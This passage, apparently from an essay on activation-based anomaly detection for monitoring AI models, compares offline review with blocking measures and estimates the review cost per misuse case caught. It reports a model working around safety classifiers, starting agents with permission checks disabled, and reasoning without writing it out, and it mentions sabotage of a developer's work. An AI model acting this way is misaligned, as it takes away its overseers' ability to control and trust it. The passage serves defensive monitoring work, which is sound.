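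Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports using the model's internals to measure whether it was aware of being tested without saying so, and includes probes for emotions. Like OpenAI's probes, these methods look for properties that someone has named, though they are used to assess a model rather than to raise alarms on live traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates automated offline monitoring of internal use from measures that block an action, such as classifiers and restricted environments. Anomaly detection would suit the offline monitoring, where a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

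Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring detected Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. As a rough base rate, this is below the 1 in 10,000 assumed in the examples here, but it counts only the cases that the monitoring detected.

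Interest in monitoring activations is growing because the text models write is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that this makes monitoring activations more urgent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

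### Whether the discoveries repay the review time

A sceptical operator could still leave out the anomaly detector. Reviewing strange conversations takes skilled people away from improving rules that are known to work, and most of what they read will be harmless. New kinds of misuse also come to light through user complaints and attacks published by outside researchers, and in the AISI incident the project's maintainer noticed the malicious code. Using a language model to review a large sample of conversations might find more than a distance score does, and could also produce explanations of the findings.

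Whether reviewing anomalies is worth the time depends mostly on how often a new kind of misuse recurs. At five minutes each, 50 reviews a day take about 127 hours a month. Suppose they uncover one new kind of misuse a month, three months earlier than it would otherwise have been noticed, and a new rule raises the share of cases detected from 20 to 90 percent. If this misuse happens ten times a day, the early rule catches 630 additional cases, which works out to 12 minutes of review per case. If it happens once a week, the rule catches nine additional cases, at 14 hours each. Fourteen hours is far too long to spend catching a piece of spam, but very little for catching a model's attempt to sabotage its developer's work.

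The other ways of noticing misuse also depend on someone seeing the harm. A user who gets help with a crime won't complain, and a model that hides its reasons may leave nothing in the text for another model to find. Searching the activations helps most in these cases, which are also the hardest for reviewers to confirm.

Offline review can't prevent the first case of a harm. If even one case would be unacceptable, the operator needs to restrict what the model can do, regardless of the detectors' results.

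For everything else, an operator can find out by trying. It could divide its review hours among the strangest conversations, a random sample and conversations picked by a language model, without telling reviewers which is which. If reviewing the strangest ones has produced no new rules after six months, the operator should spend that time on something else.
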